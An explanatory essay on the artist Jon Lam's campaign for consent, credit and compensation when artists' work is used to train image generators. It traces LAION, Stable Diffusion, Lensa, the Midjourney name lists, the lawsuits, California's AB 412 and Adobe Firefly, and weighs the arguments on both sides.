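# Jon Lam's arguments on consent, credit and compensation for AI training data

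## Who Jon Lam is and how artists' pictures became training data

Jon Lam is a storyboard artist and character designer for games and animation who campaigns against the use of artists' work in AI without their permission. His campaign targets image generators, programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers train these programs on enormous numbers of captioned pictures, called training data. The developers of the best-known generators of 2022 got their training data by scraping, or collecting material from websites automatically and in bulk. Lam argues that the people who made those pictures should have had the chance to refuse, and that developers owe them acknowledgement and money. Artists sum up these demands as consent, credit and compensation.

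After introducing Lam, this section follows a single picture from an artist's gallery page to a finished model, because much of the dispute is about who copied what and at which stage.

### Lam and Create Don't Scrape

Lam's background is in comics and character design, but he soon moved into storyboarding, as he told Toon Boom in *Jon Lam on Echonauts and upgrading your visual storytelling skills*. A storyboard is a series of rough drawings that plans a scene's shots before it is animated. He drew boards for Overwatch 2 at the game company Blizzard and also worked on the animated series Star Trek: Prodigy and Invincible. He then became a senior storyboard and concept artist at Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends. LightBox Expo's page *Jon Lam*, for his October 2023 appearance at the artists' convention in Pasadena, also lists Valorant, Diablo IV and X-Men '97 among his credits, along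 with two titles of his own, Super Punchy Girl and Echonauts.

Lam was still at Riot in May 2024, apparently the date of his latest firmly dated press remarks, but he may have moved since. He told Variety VIP+, in *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*, that contracts should separate the delivery of a drawing from the delivery of "a digital version of your skills". Under the terms he proposed, a studio could use the drawing for reference but not for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of pictures such as one artist's work. Studios normally own what they hire artists to draw, so Lam has no legal right to withhold much of his professional work. His remark shows that his complaint extends beyond copyright in finished pictures, as it must if it is to cover that work.

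Jon Lam founded the campaign Create Don't Scrape with his wife, Gen Lam. According to the LightBox Expo biography, it aims to spread knowledge and connect artists with sympathetic computer scientists, machine learning experts, lawyers and lawmakers, so that the public and legislators learn about the exploitation of data and labour. It's Nice That (2024) named Jon Lam as the only founder, but the biography is the better authority. The founding date is unclear. Lam was publicly objecting to the portrait app Lensa in December 2022, and the campaign was running by October 2023.

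At the convention that month, Lam sat on a panel called "Create, Don't Scrape: Glaze protection from AI" with the artists Steven Zapata, Mia Araujo and Karla Ortiz and the computer scientist Ben Y. Zhao. Glaze is a program that makes small changes to a picture to stop models from copying its style, so the panel did roughly what the campaign promises by bringing artists together with someone who builds tools. The link to lawyers showed a few weeks later, when Lam circulated a list of artists' names tied to the image generator Midjourney. As Cosmic Book News reported in *Comic Book Artists Part Of Database Used to Train Midjourney AI*, he wanted the artists on it to send complaints to the Saveri law firm, which represents artists suing the company.

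### From a gallery page to a model

The process starts when artists post their work online, which nearly all of them do. In a survey in *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the program, over 95% of the artists who responded said they post their art online. Professional artists passed the survey around their own community groups, so people already worried about AI are probably over-represented. This bias matters less for the figure on posting art than for the survey's questions about fear of AI.

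Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007, then uses software to crawl the web and stores the results for anyone to use. According to the human rights group ICAAD, in *Generative AI and Artistic Rights* (2024), it collects only the HTML of each page, the code that a browser turns into text and layout. This code contains a picture's address, so at this point the crawl has recorded where the picture is but has not copied it.

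Site owners can turn the crawler away by adding a line to robots.txt, a file of instructions for visiting programs. This is an opt-out system, so the material is available unless somebody objects. The file belongs to whoever runs the site, so an illustrator with a gallery on DeviantArt or ArtStation cannot edit it. Large publishers have had more leverage, and ICAAD reported that Common Crawl agreed in 2023 to remove The New York Times's content. But Common Crawl's assurances to publishers may be worth less than they looked, since an investigation by The Atlantic in November 2025 found that it had misled them about what it respected.

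The caption comes from the same code. Web authors can attach a short description, called alt text, to an image. Screen readers read it aloud for blind users, and it appears if the image fails to load. LAION, a German non-profit, used a script to extract the addresses of images with alt text from Common Crawl's files, and treated the alt text as captions. If a gallery's alt text gives a painting's title and painter, the painter's name ends up in the caption.

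A great deal of alt text is useless (file names, shop slogans), so LAION filtered it with CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP converts a picture into one list of numbers, u, and a text into another, v, and the match between them is the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The closer the score is to 1, the better the words fit the picture. For English captions, LAION dropped everything that scored under 0.28, and the filtering as a whole removed around nine-tenths of some 50 billion candidates. CLIP cannot score a picture from its web address alone, so LAION had to download the images to run the filter. It did not publish them, but this brief copying later mattered in court.

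The score measures how well the words fit the picture. It doesn't show who owns the picture or whether they would mind its use. The captions are little help with this either. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Schultz searched a 40-million-image subset of LAION's data for the word "copyright". One caption listed McGill University as the copyright holder of an early nineteenth-century profile of Napoleon that is almost certainly in the public domain. Another credited Ticketmaster with a Peter Frampton album cover photograph that belongs to the photographer, Richard E. Allen. Schultz had no doubt that many of the images are under copyright, but he had difficulty telling which. A developer who wanted to ask permission could not have worked from this list alone, though it wasn't designed for that purpose.

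In March 2022, LAION published LAION-5B, a table of about 5.85 billion entries. Each entry has a link to a picture, a caption and some scores, including an estimate of whether the picture carries a watermark. The table contains no image files.

That detail matters to both sides. When a stock photographer demanded that LAION delete his pictures, LAION replied that it had nothing to delete, and its lawyers billed him €979 for an unjustified claim, according to *LAION Roars*, a 2023 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The photographer sued, and a Hamburg court dismissed the case in September 2024. The same arrangement makes it nearly pointless for artists to object afterward, because removing an entry from the list doesn't affect the copies other people have already downloaded or the models they have already trained.

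But the open list also gave artists their best evidence. By September 2022, they could use a search tool to look up their own work in it. Companies that keep their data private give artists no comparable way to check. A list of 4,700 artists' names connected with Midjourney became public because it was an exhibit in a lawsuit, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I. Art Generator*, and Lam helped spread it.

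Developers make lasting copies of the pictures when they download them to train a model. They run a program that requests each file on the list from the server that hosts it and saves it, which leaves them with millions or billions of actual pictures.

Training itself, for Stable Diffusion and most generators like it, uses a method called diffusion. The software first squeezes each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, x₀, which saves computing. It then mixes in random noise, ε:

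xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ sets how much of the picture survives. The picture is almost clean when aₜ is near 1 and almost pure static when it is near 0. The model receives the noisy version xₜ, the noise level t and the caption c, and estimates the noise that was added. The error is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖². After each batch of pictures, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and it repeats this across the whole collection. When training ends, the developer keeps the numbers and no longer needs the pictures.

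To make a new image, the program reverses the process. It starts from static and removes a little estimated noise at a time, guided by the user's text. Because the program was trained on captions as well as images, words that often appeared with a certain look, including artists' names, tend to reproduce that look. This is why users can type an artist's name or a style label, known as a style prompt, to get pictures that resemble that work. The artist's name helps the user control the image but does not serve as a credit.

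The half-legible signatures that people noticed in the corners of generated portraits in December 2022 have a similar explanation. Paintings in the training data often have a scribble in a lower corner, so the model produces one there, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Popular A.I. Photo App Lensa Stealing From Artists?* Many artists took the marks for the remains of one person's signature, which is less accurate. The marks are rather good evidence that signed artwork was in the data, but weak evidence that any one picture was copied.

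### Who made LAION, and who sold what came of it

Hobbyists started LAION. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, met two co-founders on a chat server for AI enthusiasts. They decided to build a dataset in early 2021, after OpenAI announced its first DALL·E image generator. OpenAI had released its CLIP model but not the pictures it was trained on, and the volunteers did not want large companies to be the only ones with data on that scale. Their first list, of 400 million image-text pairs, came out in August 2021. Google used it, together with private data, to train its Imagen model.

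*LAION Roars* put the cost of assembling the data at roughly $10,000, which came from crowdfunding, a donation from the AI company Hugging Face, and between $9,000 and $10,000 from Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. Stability AI then trained Stable Diffusion on about 2 billion of LAION-5B's images. It developed the model with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway, and released it openly in August 2022. By 2023 Stability AI was seeking a valuation of $4 billion.

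Critics call it data laundering when someone gathers material for research, where the rules are looser, and a company then puts it into a commercial product. The designer Martin Perhiniak made this complaint in a video in which Lam also appears. According to Cartoon Brew's summary in *Artists Share AI Experiences And Anxieties In New Video Essay*, he said that the dataset was for research only and that companies were exploiting it within months.

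The events did happen in that order, but the word "laundering" also implies a plan, and there is less evidence of one. It looks bad that a donor went on to become a major commercial user, but Schuhmann worked unpaid and turned down job offers from technology firms, which would be unusual for someone acting as a front. The harm artists complain of doesn't depend on anyone having planned it.

Anyone could build on Stable Diffusion, and Prisma Labs soon used it to add a feature called Magic Avatars to its photo app, Lensa. Users uploaded 10 to 20 selfies and got back dozens of portraits in styles such as manga or fantasy. Hyperallergic, in *Read This Before You Jump on the Lensa "Magic Avatar" Trend*, gave the price as $7.99, or $3.99 on a trial, and reported that the app had reached number one in both Apple's and Google's stores within days. Lensa used a model that others had trained on pictures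 from LAION's list. Prisma was therefore the third organisation in the chain, after LAION and Stability AI, which made it hard to say which of them should have asked the artists for permission.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew both of its big lists and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The clean-up dealt with illegal content and did not address artists' permission.

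The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, a duty that has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. An early draft would have gone further and required them to disclose the copyrighted works they used. *LAION Roars* described this as difficult for scraped material. The summary can identify the main datasets and sources, but an illustrator in 2026 can't use it to check whether a particular drawing was included, as was possible with the old LAION list.

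### Where the three-part demand comes from

Lam did not invent the phrase "consent, credit and compensation", and it is not clear who did. The programme for his 2023 LightBox Expo panel, *Create, Don't Scrape*, promised a discussion of the scraping of art "without Consent, Credit, Compensation". The same three grievances were already central to the lawsuit that Ortiz, his fellow panellist, and two other artists had brought against Stability AI and others in January 2023. They had not agreed to the inclusion of their work in LAION's data, the companies had not paid them, and the generated images did not acknowledge them. Over 15,000 writers, including Margaret Atwood and Dan Brown, endorsed an open letter that year making the same demands for text.

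By the end of 2023, the subject had reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. An FTC staff report (2023) on a discussion with creative workers has a section on consent defaults, the choice between opt-in, where developers may use a work only if its maker agrees, and opt-out, where they may use it unless the maker objects. The campaigning has since spread well beyond illustrators. Musicians including Kate Bush and Hans Zimmer took part in a silent protest album that reached number 38 in the British charts in 2025, and a protest book, *Don't Steal This Book*, followed in March 2026 (Copyright Alliance, *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*).

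## Lam's case that artists are owed consent, credit and compensation

Lam has mostly argued in short posts and in remarks to reporters, so he tends to leave out the steps that join one claim to the next. With those steps filled in as favourably as possible, his argument goes like this:

1. Developers built image generators out of artists' pictures and did not ask the artists first. Lam and Gen Ishihara, then his fiancée, made this claim in a post in December 2022.
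2. Companies earn money from the generators and the artists get none of it. This comes from the same post.
3. An artist's style is "actually our identity" and "what makes us marketable to clients". These are Lam's own words, from a newspaper interview that month.
4. A generator trained on an artist's pictures can produce new work in the same style, so its developer has acquired part of the artist's skill as well as the pictures. This step is a reconstruction. It leans on Lam's phrase "a digital version of your skills", but he was talking about studios that fine-tune models on work they commissioned, and not about scraping.
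5. A company that builds a product out of people's work and skill should get their agreement, name them and pay them, even where no law requires it. This is also a reconstruction. The nearest thing in the 2022 post is a remark that the law had not caught up with AI, followed by "But that doesn't make it okay."

It follows that developers owe artists consent, credit and compensation.

Lam's case depends mostly on the moral rule in the fifth step, which isn't obvious as it stands. Profiting from somebody's work can't be enough to create a debt, since a hotel next to a famous cathedral makes money from the architect's work and owes the architect nothing. Unlike the hotel, which doesn't compete with the architect, image generators compete with illustrators for some of the same clients, and they can do so because of what illustrators made. This is why Lam needs the claims about style and skill.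 It also means his case is weaker for pictures that contributed nothing distinctive, such as a shop's product photos, and LAION's lists contain a great many of those.

### Consent and the Lensa post

Ishihara and Lam posted a series of slides on Facebook and Instagram at the height of the craze for Lensa's avatars. Gone Trending covered the slides after they went viral, mostly in paraphrase. In the slides, they traced the pictures from LAION's non-profit collection to Stable Diffusion, "valued at $1 billion", and then to Lensa, whose users had spent $29 million, while the artists with work in the collection had made nothing.

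Neither the $1 billion nor the $29 million is profit, so the contrast with zero is less stark than it looks on a slide, though the zero is right. The $1 billion was investors' valuation of the company Stability AI, which reflected expected future earnings. The $29 million was what users had paid before the app stores took their commission and Prisma Labs paid for computing.

The post called this data laundering because pictures gathered for research had ended up in a paid app. Each organisation had a partial excuse. LAION had a research purpose, Stability AI had used a public dataset, and Prisma had used an openly released model. Nobody asked the artists, who, as My Modern Met pointed out, could neither opt in to the collection nor opt out of it. According to The Art Newspaper, LAION had asked people to use its data only for academic research. A request isn't binding, but this one makes it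 harder for the commercial users to say they were using the data as its makers intended.

The best support for the claim about consent came from David Holz, the founder of the AI developer Midjourney. In a 2022 interview with Forbes, recounted by Smithsonian Magazine, he acknowledged that his company had not sought consent from living artists. He said there was no way to find a picture on the internet and automatically trace it to an owner. Asked whether artists could opt out, he said the company was "looking at that".

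Holz's excuse is partly right, since the captions in LAION's data are a poor guide to ownership. But it only explains why a developer couldn't ask everyone whose picture turned up in a bulk download. Developers could have started with pictures whose owners they knew, and accepted a smaller collection. It may not have been possible to build a good generator that way in 2022, but a defender of Lam would say that this doesn't affect what the artists were owed.

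Ishihara and Lam wanted regulation that would let AI art coexist with human artists, and did not ask for a ban. They also wanted users to know where the pictures came from, without blaming people who had already tried the app. Gone Trending reported, apparently from the slides, that the FTC had begun making companies destroy AI models built on data collected "in bad faith or illegally".

Those orders are a better precedent for the remedy than for the offence, because they concerned personal data, such as the users' photographs that the app company Everalbum had used to develop face recognition, rather than illustrations on public gallery pages. An order against Stability AI also could not have recalled the copies of Stable Diffusion that thousands of people had already downloaded. Lam's position is moderate about the technology, since it would have allowed new generators trained on licensed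 pictures. But requiring developers to get permission first, with destruction as the penalty, is drastic, because it would have condemned nearly all the generators people were using in 2022.

### Credit, style and identity

The New York Times' *How Is Everyone Making Those A.I. Selfies?* (2022) contains Lam's fullest statement on style. He anticipated the reply "you can't copyright a style" and did not dispute it as a matter of law, but argued that style sets artists apart and gets them hired. An art director who wants a certain look searches portfolios until she finds it and then calls the artist, but she may not call if she can get the look by typing the artist's name. Ben Y. Zhao, the computer scientist who later joined Lam's panel on Glaze, made much the same point in a March 2023 talk covered by LMU Magazine (2023). He said that besides losing income, artists may have their identity,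 or brand, diluted.

Copyright protects particular pictures but not styles, and for good reason. If it protected styles, the first person to work in one could charge everyone who used it later. The artists suing Midjourney and Stability AI unintentionally provide an example. Their court papers described Karla Ortiz's style as a mixture of "classical realism and impressionism" and Gerald Brom's as a combination of "classical realism, gothic and counterculture aesthetics". Both painters took classical realism from someone else, so they too would owe money if style were property.

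Lam's argument survives this objection in a narrower form. Anyone may paint gothic fantasy, but a company that lets customers type "Brom" to get it is using Brom's reputation to control what its product makes. Brom can reasonably object to the company's use of the link between his name and his look, which he built over a career and which no one else shares. This argument fits style prompts well but fits Lensa rather badly, because Lensa's customers chose from themes such as "cosmic", "fairy princess" and "anime" and did not type in anyone's name.

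Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes and the post's main example, is a clearer case. Ishihara and Lam wrote that people had used his name as a prompt around 93,000 times, and his name had ended up attached to an AI picture he didn't make. Printing "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" under every such picture would be credit of a sort, but it would make the false attribution worse. So the most sensible reading of Lam's demand is that artists should control how companies and users attach their names to generated work, which makes credit depend on consent.

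Companies can partly achieve this without retraining their models. The Center for Art Law (2023) noted that Stability AI made it harder in late 2022 to imitate certain artists, including Rutkowski, but that it was unclear who decided which artists could be imitated. According to the artists' *First Amended Complaint* (2023), Stability AI's models had stopped accepting Rutkowski's name and those of the three original plaintiffs, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Ortiz. But a user can still describe an artist's style, or upload one of the artist's pictures and ask for something similar. Midjourney released a feature for using uploaded pictures this way one day after the artists first sued.

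### The Midjourney lists

On 31 December 2023, Lam posted screenshots from Midjourney's server on the chat platform Discord and wrote that its developers had been caught "creating a database of Artists (who have been dehumanized to styles)". He told people who write prompts that their "skills" were not their own. As the post quickly spread, people confused two different lists.

The shorter list has about 4,700 names. Holz linked to it on Discord in February 2022, around the launch of Midjourney's first version, while promoting what he called a "style feature". He told users that "we were very liberal in building out the dictionary" and that it was "mostly artist names". The artists' lawyers attached the list to their complaint in November 2023, so it had been public for a month when Lam drew attention to it. The longer list has about 16,000 names, which Smithsonian Magazine described as "proposed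 additions". Much of the coverage treated the two lists as one. Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public*, for example, gave the larger number for the whole style list.

Lam's screenshots also contained messages between people on the server. Holz said that the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", a fantasy card game known for its illustrations. Brad Templeton, a software developer, warned him about a possible "copyright problem". Another member joked that they could solve the legal problems by using scraped datasets and "conveniently forget what you used to train the model", and four people responded with an approving emoji. This is presumably what Lam meant by "laundering". The messages are evidence that people close to Midjourney saw the legal risk and that some found it funny, but they are poor evidence of a company policy, since the joke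 did not come from Holz and nobody has tied it to a decision.

The lists do prove that Midjourney deliberately offered artists' names to its users as style prompts. The Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* reports that Midjourney's written tips also advised users to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style," with Rutkowski as an example, and that the company removed this advice two weeks after the lawsuit began. Midjourney's printed magazine also published prompts containing Brom's and Rutkowski's names.

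The lists don't prove that Midjourney trained on the work of everyone named, although many people read them that way. The Daily Dot's *Are you on it?* (2024) described the names as part of the "training corpus", but someone can copy names from Wikipedia without collecting any art. The names appear to have been copied in bulk. They include a six-year-old who had made a drawing for a hospital fundraiser, and PetaPixel's *Court Docs Reveal Midjourney Wanted to Copy the Style of These Photographers* (2024) found companies such as Disney and Nintendo among the entries. ICv2, a trade news site for comics and games, noticed that the list left out prominent comics artists such as Dav Pilkey and Peach Momoko, and that Black artists seemed under-represented. Pilkey's absence doesn't mean that Midjourney's data contained none of his drawings.

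One screenshot may be stronger evidence. In it, The Art Newspaper reported, Holz appeared to welcome the addition of 16,000 artists to the program's training. If he meant that the company would train on their pictures, the longer sheet is more than a vocabulary list, but he may only have meant that the program would recognise more names.

There are better tests for individual artists. The lawyers found the plaintiffs' pictures in LAION's lists and quoted Holz saying that Midjourney's data included "some open ones like laion". They also ran the same prompt with and without an artist's name. When they asked Midjourney for a teacher, adding Brom's name produced demonic figures and skulls, and adding Andersen's produced variations on the main character of her comic. A model can't do this unless its training data connected the name with the look, though the pictures responsible could include fan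 art or imitations. The lawyers chose which results to show, but anybody on the list could have repeated the test with their own name.

The lists mattered in court for a reason closer to Lam's remark about identity. The judge had dismissed an earlier claim over the artists' publicity rights, so five of them brought two new claims against Midjourney. They argued that the name list and a showcase of users' pictures would make buyers think the artists endorsed the product, and that their styles were trade dress, the distinctive look by which customers recognise a seller's goods. Midjourney replied that names taken from Wikipedia and a card game could hardly suggest endorsement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) let both claims go ahead, but said some of the style descriptions were vague and possibly too broad if taken alone. It has not decided whether any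 buyer was misled. In June 2025 it treated the contents of the training data as irrelevant to both claims, according to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). An artist could therefore win on the use of her name without proving that Midjourney trained on any of her pictures.

### Compensation and the labour argument

Lam accepts the usual argument for paying artists, which is that companies used pictures the artists owned. But this argument does little for people in his own job, whose employers own most of what they draw. His LightBox Expo biography includes the phrase "data and labor exploitation", and the labor part covers studio work.

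In comments to Variety VIP+, Lam distinguished between delivering an asset and delivering "a digital version of your skills". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a studio pays an artist $20,000 for 40 character designs, or $500 each. It then fine-tunes a model on them and generates 60 more designs that it would otherwise have ordered from the same artist. At the same rate, the artist loses $30,000 in future work. The studio paid a fair price for the 40 drawings but nothing for the means of making the next 60, and owning the drawings doesn't show that it bought those means too.

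Under the contract terms Lam proposed, people at the studio could still pin the drawings on a wall and draw from them, but could not feed them to a model. An artist willing to allow fine-tuning could ask for a separate fee or for a share of later revenue, a possibility Variety VIP+ raised. A workable clause would also have to specify how long the studio may keep the model and whether it may use it on other productions. Actors have already fought over the same questions with digital scans of their bodies.

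An employer could object that workers have always passed on their skills. A studio can hire a junior artist to learn a senior artist's style, and it owes the senior artist nothing extra. Fine-tuning a model differs mainly in scale and speed, since a junior artist takes years to train, draws at human speed and can leave. That difference seems enough to justify paying the artist separately for fine-tuning. It doesn't clearly make fine-tuning wrong when the artist knew about it and agreed to the fee, and Lam's wording doesn't commit him to saying it does.

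Bargaining power is the bigger difficulty. In its 2024 agreement, the Animation Guild, the union for Hollywood animation workers, tried and failed to restrict AI training on its members' work. It also failed to win the right to refuse to use generative AI, a right that screenwriters had won the year before. Sam Tung, a storyboard artist on the guild's negotiating committee, doubted that studios would accept a complete ban on training. A freelancer who needs the income is unlikely to get a clause that a union couldn't. The Concept Art Association, an advocacy group, has hired a lawyer to draft standard wording, which saves artists the cost of drafting but gives them no more bargaining power.

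Artists do have some leverage, because a studio that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion takes on the legal risk of everything Stable Diffusion was trained on. Lam said that artists had to explain to their team leads and union representatives how the technology infringed their employers' intellectual property as well as their own, and to "supply receipts". This argument is shrewd because it appeals to the studio's interest as an owner. It would stop working if studios could get a base model trained entirely on licensed material, and the artist in the example above would still lose the $30,000.

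By September 2026, Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, was also urging artists to bargain over consent, credit and pay, as Lang (2026) reported in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*. Katzenberg's investment firm has backed a company that makes AI animation tools, and in 2023 he predicted that AI could cut the time and cost of producing animation by up to 90% within three years. Lang noted that Katzenberg mostly left open what would happen to displaced workers. Both Katzenberg and Lam call for consent, credit and compensation, but Katzenberg wants artists to negotiate the terms on which AI enters their industry, while Lam also objects to models that already exist.

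Proposals from the wider movement and from legal scholars tend to follow copyright, which leaves out studio artists. The Human Artistry Campaign, an American coalition of creative workers and companies, launched a campaign in January 2026 that cites existing licensing deals as proof that AI companies can pay for what they use, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). Pasquale and Sun (2024) proposed that AI providers remove the works of people who object and pay a levy to copyright owners whose work they use without a licence. Under either scheme, the money for Lam's Overwatch 2 storyboards would presumably go to Blizzard. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that copyright may be the wrong tool for the problems generative AI causes, even if one values consent, attribution and fair pay. Lam's remarks on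 contracts fit that view better than his campaign's focus on scraping does.

Even artists who own their pictures would get little from an equal split. If Lensa had divided the entire $29 million evenly among the 2 billion or so images behind Stable Diffusion, it would have paid about 1.5 cents per image, or roughly $7 to an illustrator with 500 images in the data. Rutkowski could argue for much more because users asked for him by name, and so could an artist whose studio had replaced her with a model trained on her work. Both would be seeking payment for the work they stood to lose, which has little to do with how many of their pictures a developer had copied.

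## The case for training without permission, and the artists' replies

Defenders of the image generators rarely deny that developers took artists' pictures without asking. They argue either that developers did not need to ask, because a model only learns from pictures as an art student does, or that nobody could have asked so many owners. More recently, they have added that artists who object can opt out. Some of these defenders are artists themselves.

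### Learning from pictures

Prisma Labs compared its software to human learners in December 2022, when artists were accusing its app Lensa of theft. In a statement quoted by The New York Times, the company wrote that the AI learned the connections between images and their descriptions, "not the artworks". According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company also said that people and AI learn styles in "semi-similar ways", but conceded that a machine lacks a person's "attention and appreciation for art".

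This is about half right as a description of training. The finished model doesn't need the pictures, but training consists of correcting errors against one artwork after another, so the software does learn from the artworks. Prisma added that Lensa's portraits weren't exact replicas of any particular work. That didn't address the claim of the Australian artist Kim Leutwyler, who recognised her own style in them (The Conversation, 2022), because she could be right even if no portrait copied one of her paintings.

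Lam told The New York Times that a picture isn't new "if the artist's signature is still there". This was a poor example, because the signature-like scribbles in the generated pictures reflect a general pattern in signed paintings, and Prisma said its software learned roughly that kind of pattern.

A more careful defence holds that the developer does the studying and the model is an instrument, so the argument doesn't depend on machines resembling people. Anyone may study a painting to learn how light falls on armour, and the painter doesn't own the answer. Timm, Dadabots and colleagues argued in *Artists Using Generative AI*, a submission to the US Copyright Office, that the law should leave people free to study existing works in order to make new ones, "including through the use of automated means". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed AB 412, a California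 bill on training data, in a letter citing cases where American courts allowed copyrighted material to be used without permission in search engines, thumbnail images and plagiarism detectors (EFF, 2026).

Ishihara and Lam answered the comparison between AI training and human learning in their 2022 slides. According to Gone Trending, they argued that an artist blends "reference material, personal taste and life experiences", while a generator depends on existing artistic property, which companies then use commercially without consent.

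It's hard to see why taste and life experience would excuse an artist from asking permission, even if they make art better. A beginner with no taste can learn by copying comic panels without needing the cartoonist's agreement. And if a future model acquired taste, Lam would almost certainly still want developers to ask him.

A better reason is that generators depend on the artists' works. A person can learn to draw by looking at objects and people, but a generator has only the pictures. That gives the people who made them a strong collective claim to the generator's earnings. It is a weaker argument for requiring consent, because Stable Diffusion was trained on so many images that any one illustrator's refusal would barely have changed it.

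Lam's argument about consent depends on scale. An illustrator who posted her portfolio in 2015 accepted that other people would learn from it, because a human learner takes years and then becomes only one more competitor. By posting, she did not also accept that a company would learn from everybody at once and sell the results to her clients. Scale and competition therefore bear on consent indirectly, by limiting what anyone can infer from her decision to post.

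Judges weigh the same facts when deciding fair use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), quotes a judge who ruled for Meta in 2025 but worried about an "endless stream of competing works".

This argument is strongest for pictures that artists posted before they had heard of image generators. Anyone who has posted since 2022 has had some warning, so for newer work the argument depends largely on how easily the artist could have refused.

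### The cost of asking

David Holz's excuse for Midjourney was that nobody could trace pictures to their owners. DIYPhotography's *It's official* reports that he told Forbes he would have liked pictures to carry data about their copyright owner, but "there's not a registry".

EFF wrote in its letter of 1 June 2026 that the version of AB 412 then before the state senate would require developers to keep a list of the copyrighted works they trained on, which it called "effectively impossible". The US Copyright Office keeps a register, but EFF said that nobody can search it automatically in bulk, and that it often records photographs in groups with little information about each one. Flickr may host both registered and unregistered pictures, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. EFF also expected the bill to entrench large companies, which could at least try to comply,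 and to harm independent developers who adjust existing models.

These objections count even more heavily against Lam's position than against the bill, which gave artists no right to refuse or to be paid. Developers would have to identify the owners of the works before they could ask for their consent.

But ten days later the senate amended the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) so that the artist has to start the process. She sends the developer proof of her identity and the registration numbers of her works. The developer then has 30 days to look for exact or very similar copies in its data and tell her what it found, but no longer has to work out who owns everything else. For the search, the bill suggests approximate fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a picture that still match after cropping or resizing.

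The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote on 16 June that the demands were still "often impossible to satisfy" (BSA, 2026). The objection has some merit, since a registration number doesn't show what a picture looks like, and the bill let artists withhold any copy good enough to train on. A small thumbnail would probably have been enough for a match.

The amended bill also partly eased the worry about small developers by exempting models trained only on data that anyone could get for free. An open-source project could have qualified by publishing its dataset, but somebody adjusting another company's model couldn't publish data they had never seen. The exemption might also have covered Stable Diffusion, because LAION had published its list, which artists could already search.

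At a hearing on 23 June, Eric Butler, an opponent of the bill, repeated the argument that tracing training data might shut smaller companies out of the market. *standing strong* (2026), an artist's account of the day, asked in reply whether creators weren't being shut out of their own market. It also printed the testimony of Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, who said that other industries already have to account for where their materials come from. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August.

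EFF and Holz have a good argument against making developers find every owner before training, but it doesn't apply to a developer who starts with pictures whose owners have already agreed.

### Adobe Firefly as a test

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, says it trains its Firefly image generator on licensed work, such as the pictures in its Adobe Stock library, and on work whose copyright has expired. It says it doesn't mine the web, has never trained Firefly on its customers' files and pays the contributors to Adobe Stock. If this is accurate, Holz's problem came from how he gathered pictures, and a company can sell an image generator without scraping.

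But Firefly also supports EFF's other point. Adobe already had a large picture library, built on the collection of Fotolia, a stock site it bought in 2015. A start-up would have to pay for access to a library like that.

Whether Adobe has its contributors' consent is disputed. Eric Urquhart put his pictures on Fotolia under terms that did not mention generative AI. After Adobe bought Fotolia, he says, it quietly updated the terms and later used his photographs to train Firefly without his explicit agreement. He told WIRED that there was "nothing ethical" about it. Adobe can reply that it had a licence and that it pays. On Urquhart's account, his situation resembles that of the illustrator who posted to a gallery, because he agreed to one use of his work and the company found another. Unlike the artists in LAION's lists, though, he was paid something.

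Lam's quarrel with Adobe began in June 2024, when customers noticed terms that let the company look at their files and apply machine learning to them. Many concluded that Adobe planned to train Firefly on their work. Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, said it had never planned to. On 18 June the company added a promise not to do so to its terms, according to Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024).

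"They already broke our trust," Lam said of Adobe in WIRED's *Adobe Says It Won't Train AI Using Artists' Work* (2024). He was referring to the artist Brian Kesinger, who had found AI-generated pictures in his style being sold under his name on Adobe Stock. Lam still expected Adobe to train on customers' work without their consent.

Kesinger's case is evidence that Adobe moderated Adobe Stock badly, but it doesn't show that the company would break a written promise about customers' files. It may matter more for Adobe's claim that Firefly's training data is clean. Adobe trains Firefly on Adobe Stock images, so if someone made the imitations with a model trained on scraped images and Adobe failed to filter them out, Firefly could have learned indirectly from Kesinger's work. Adobe says it has since overhauled its moderation and made it easier to report pictures that use artists' names or copy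 their styles.

Adobe's promise about training data is also limited to Firefly. The company says it may offer other developers' models in its programs, and that those developers aren't allowed to train on its customers' work. That restriction doesn't cover what they trained on beforehand, so a customer who chose Adobe for its licensed data could end up using a model trained on scraped work in an Adobe program.

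### Opting out

80 Level reported that Midjourney had no opt-out when Holz spoke to Forbes. By 2026 opponents of AB 412 were saying that artists had all the tools they needed. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the June hearing that website operators could block AI crawlers and that artists could use Glaze or Nightshade, a related program that alters pictures so that they damage models trained on them. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) likewise wrote that existing technology helps creators control how others use their work. If refusing really is easy, an artist who posts a picture today and doesn't refuse has arguably agreed to training.

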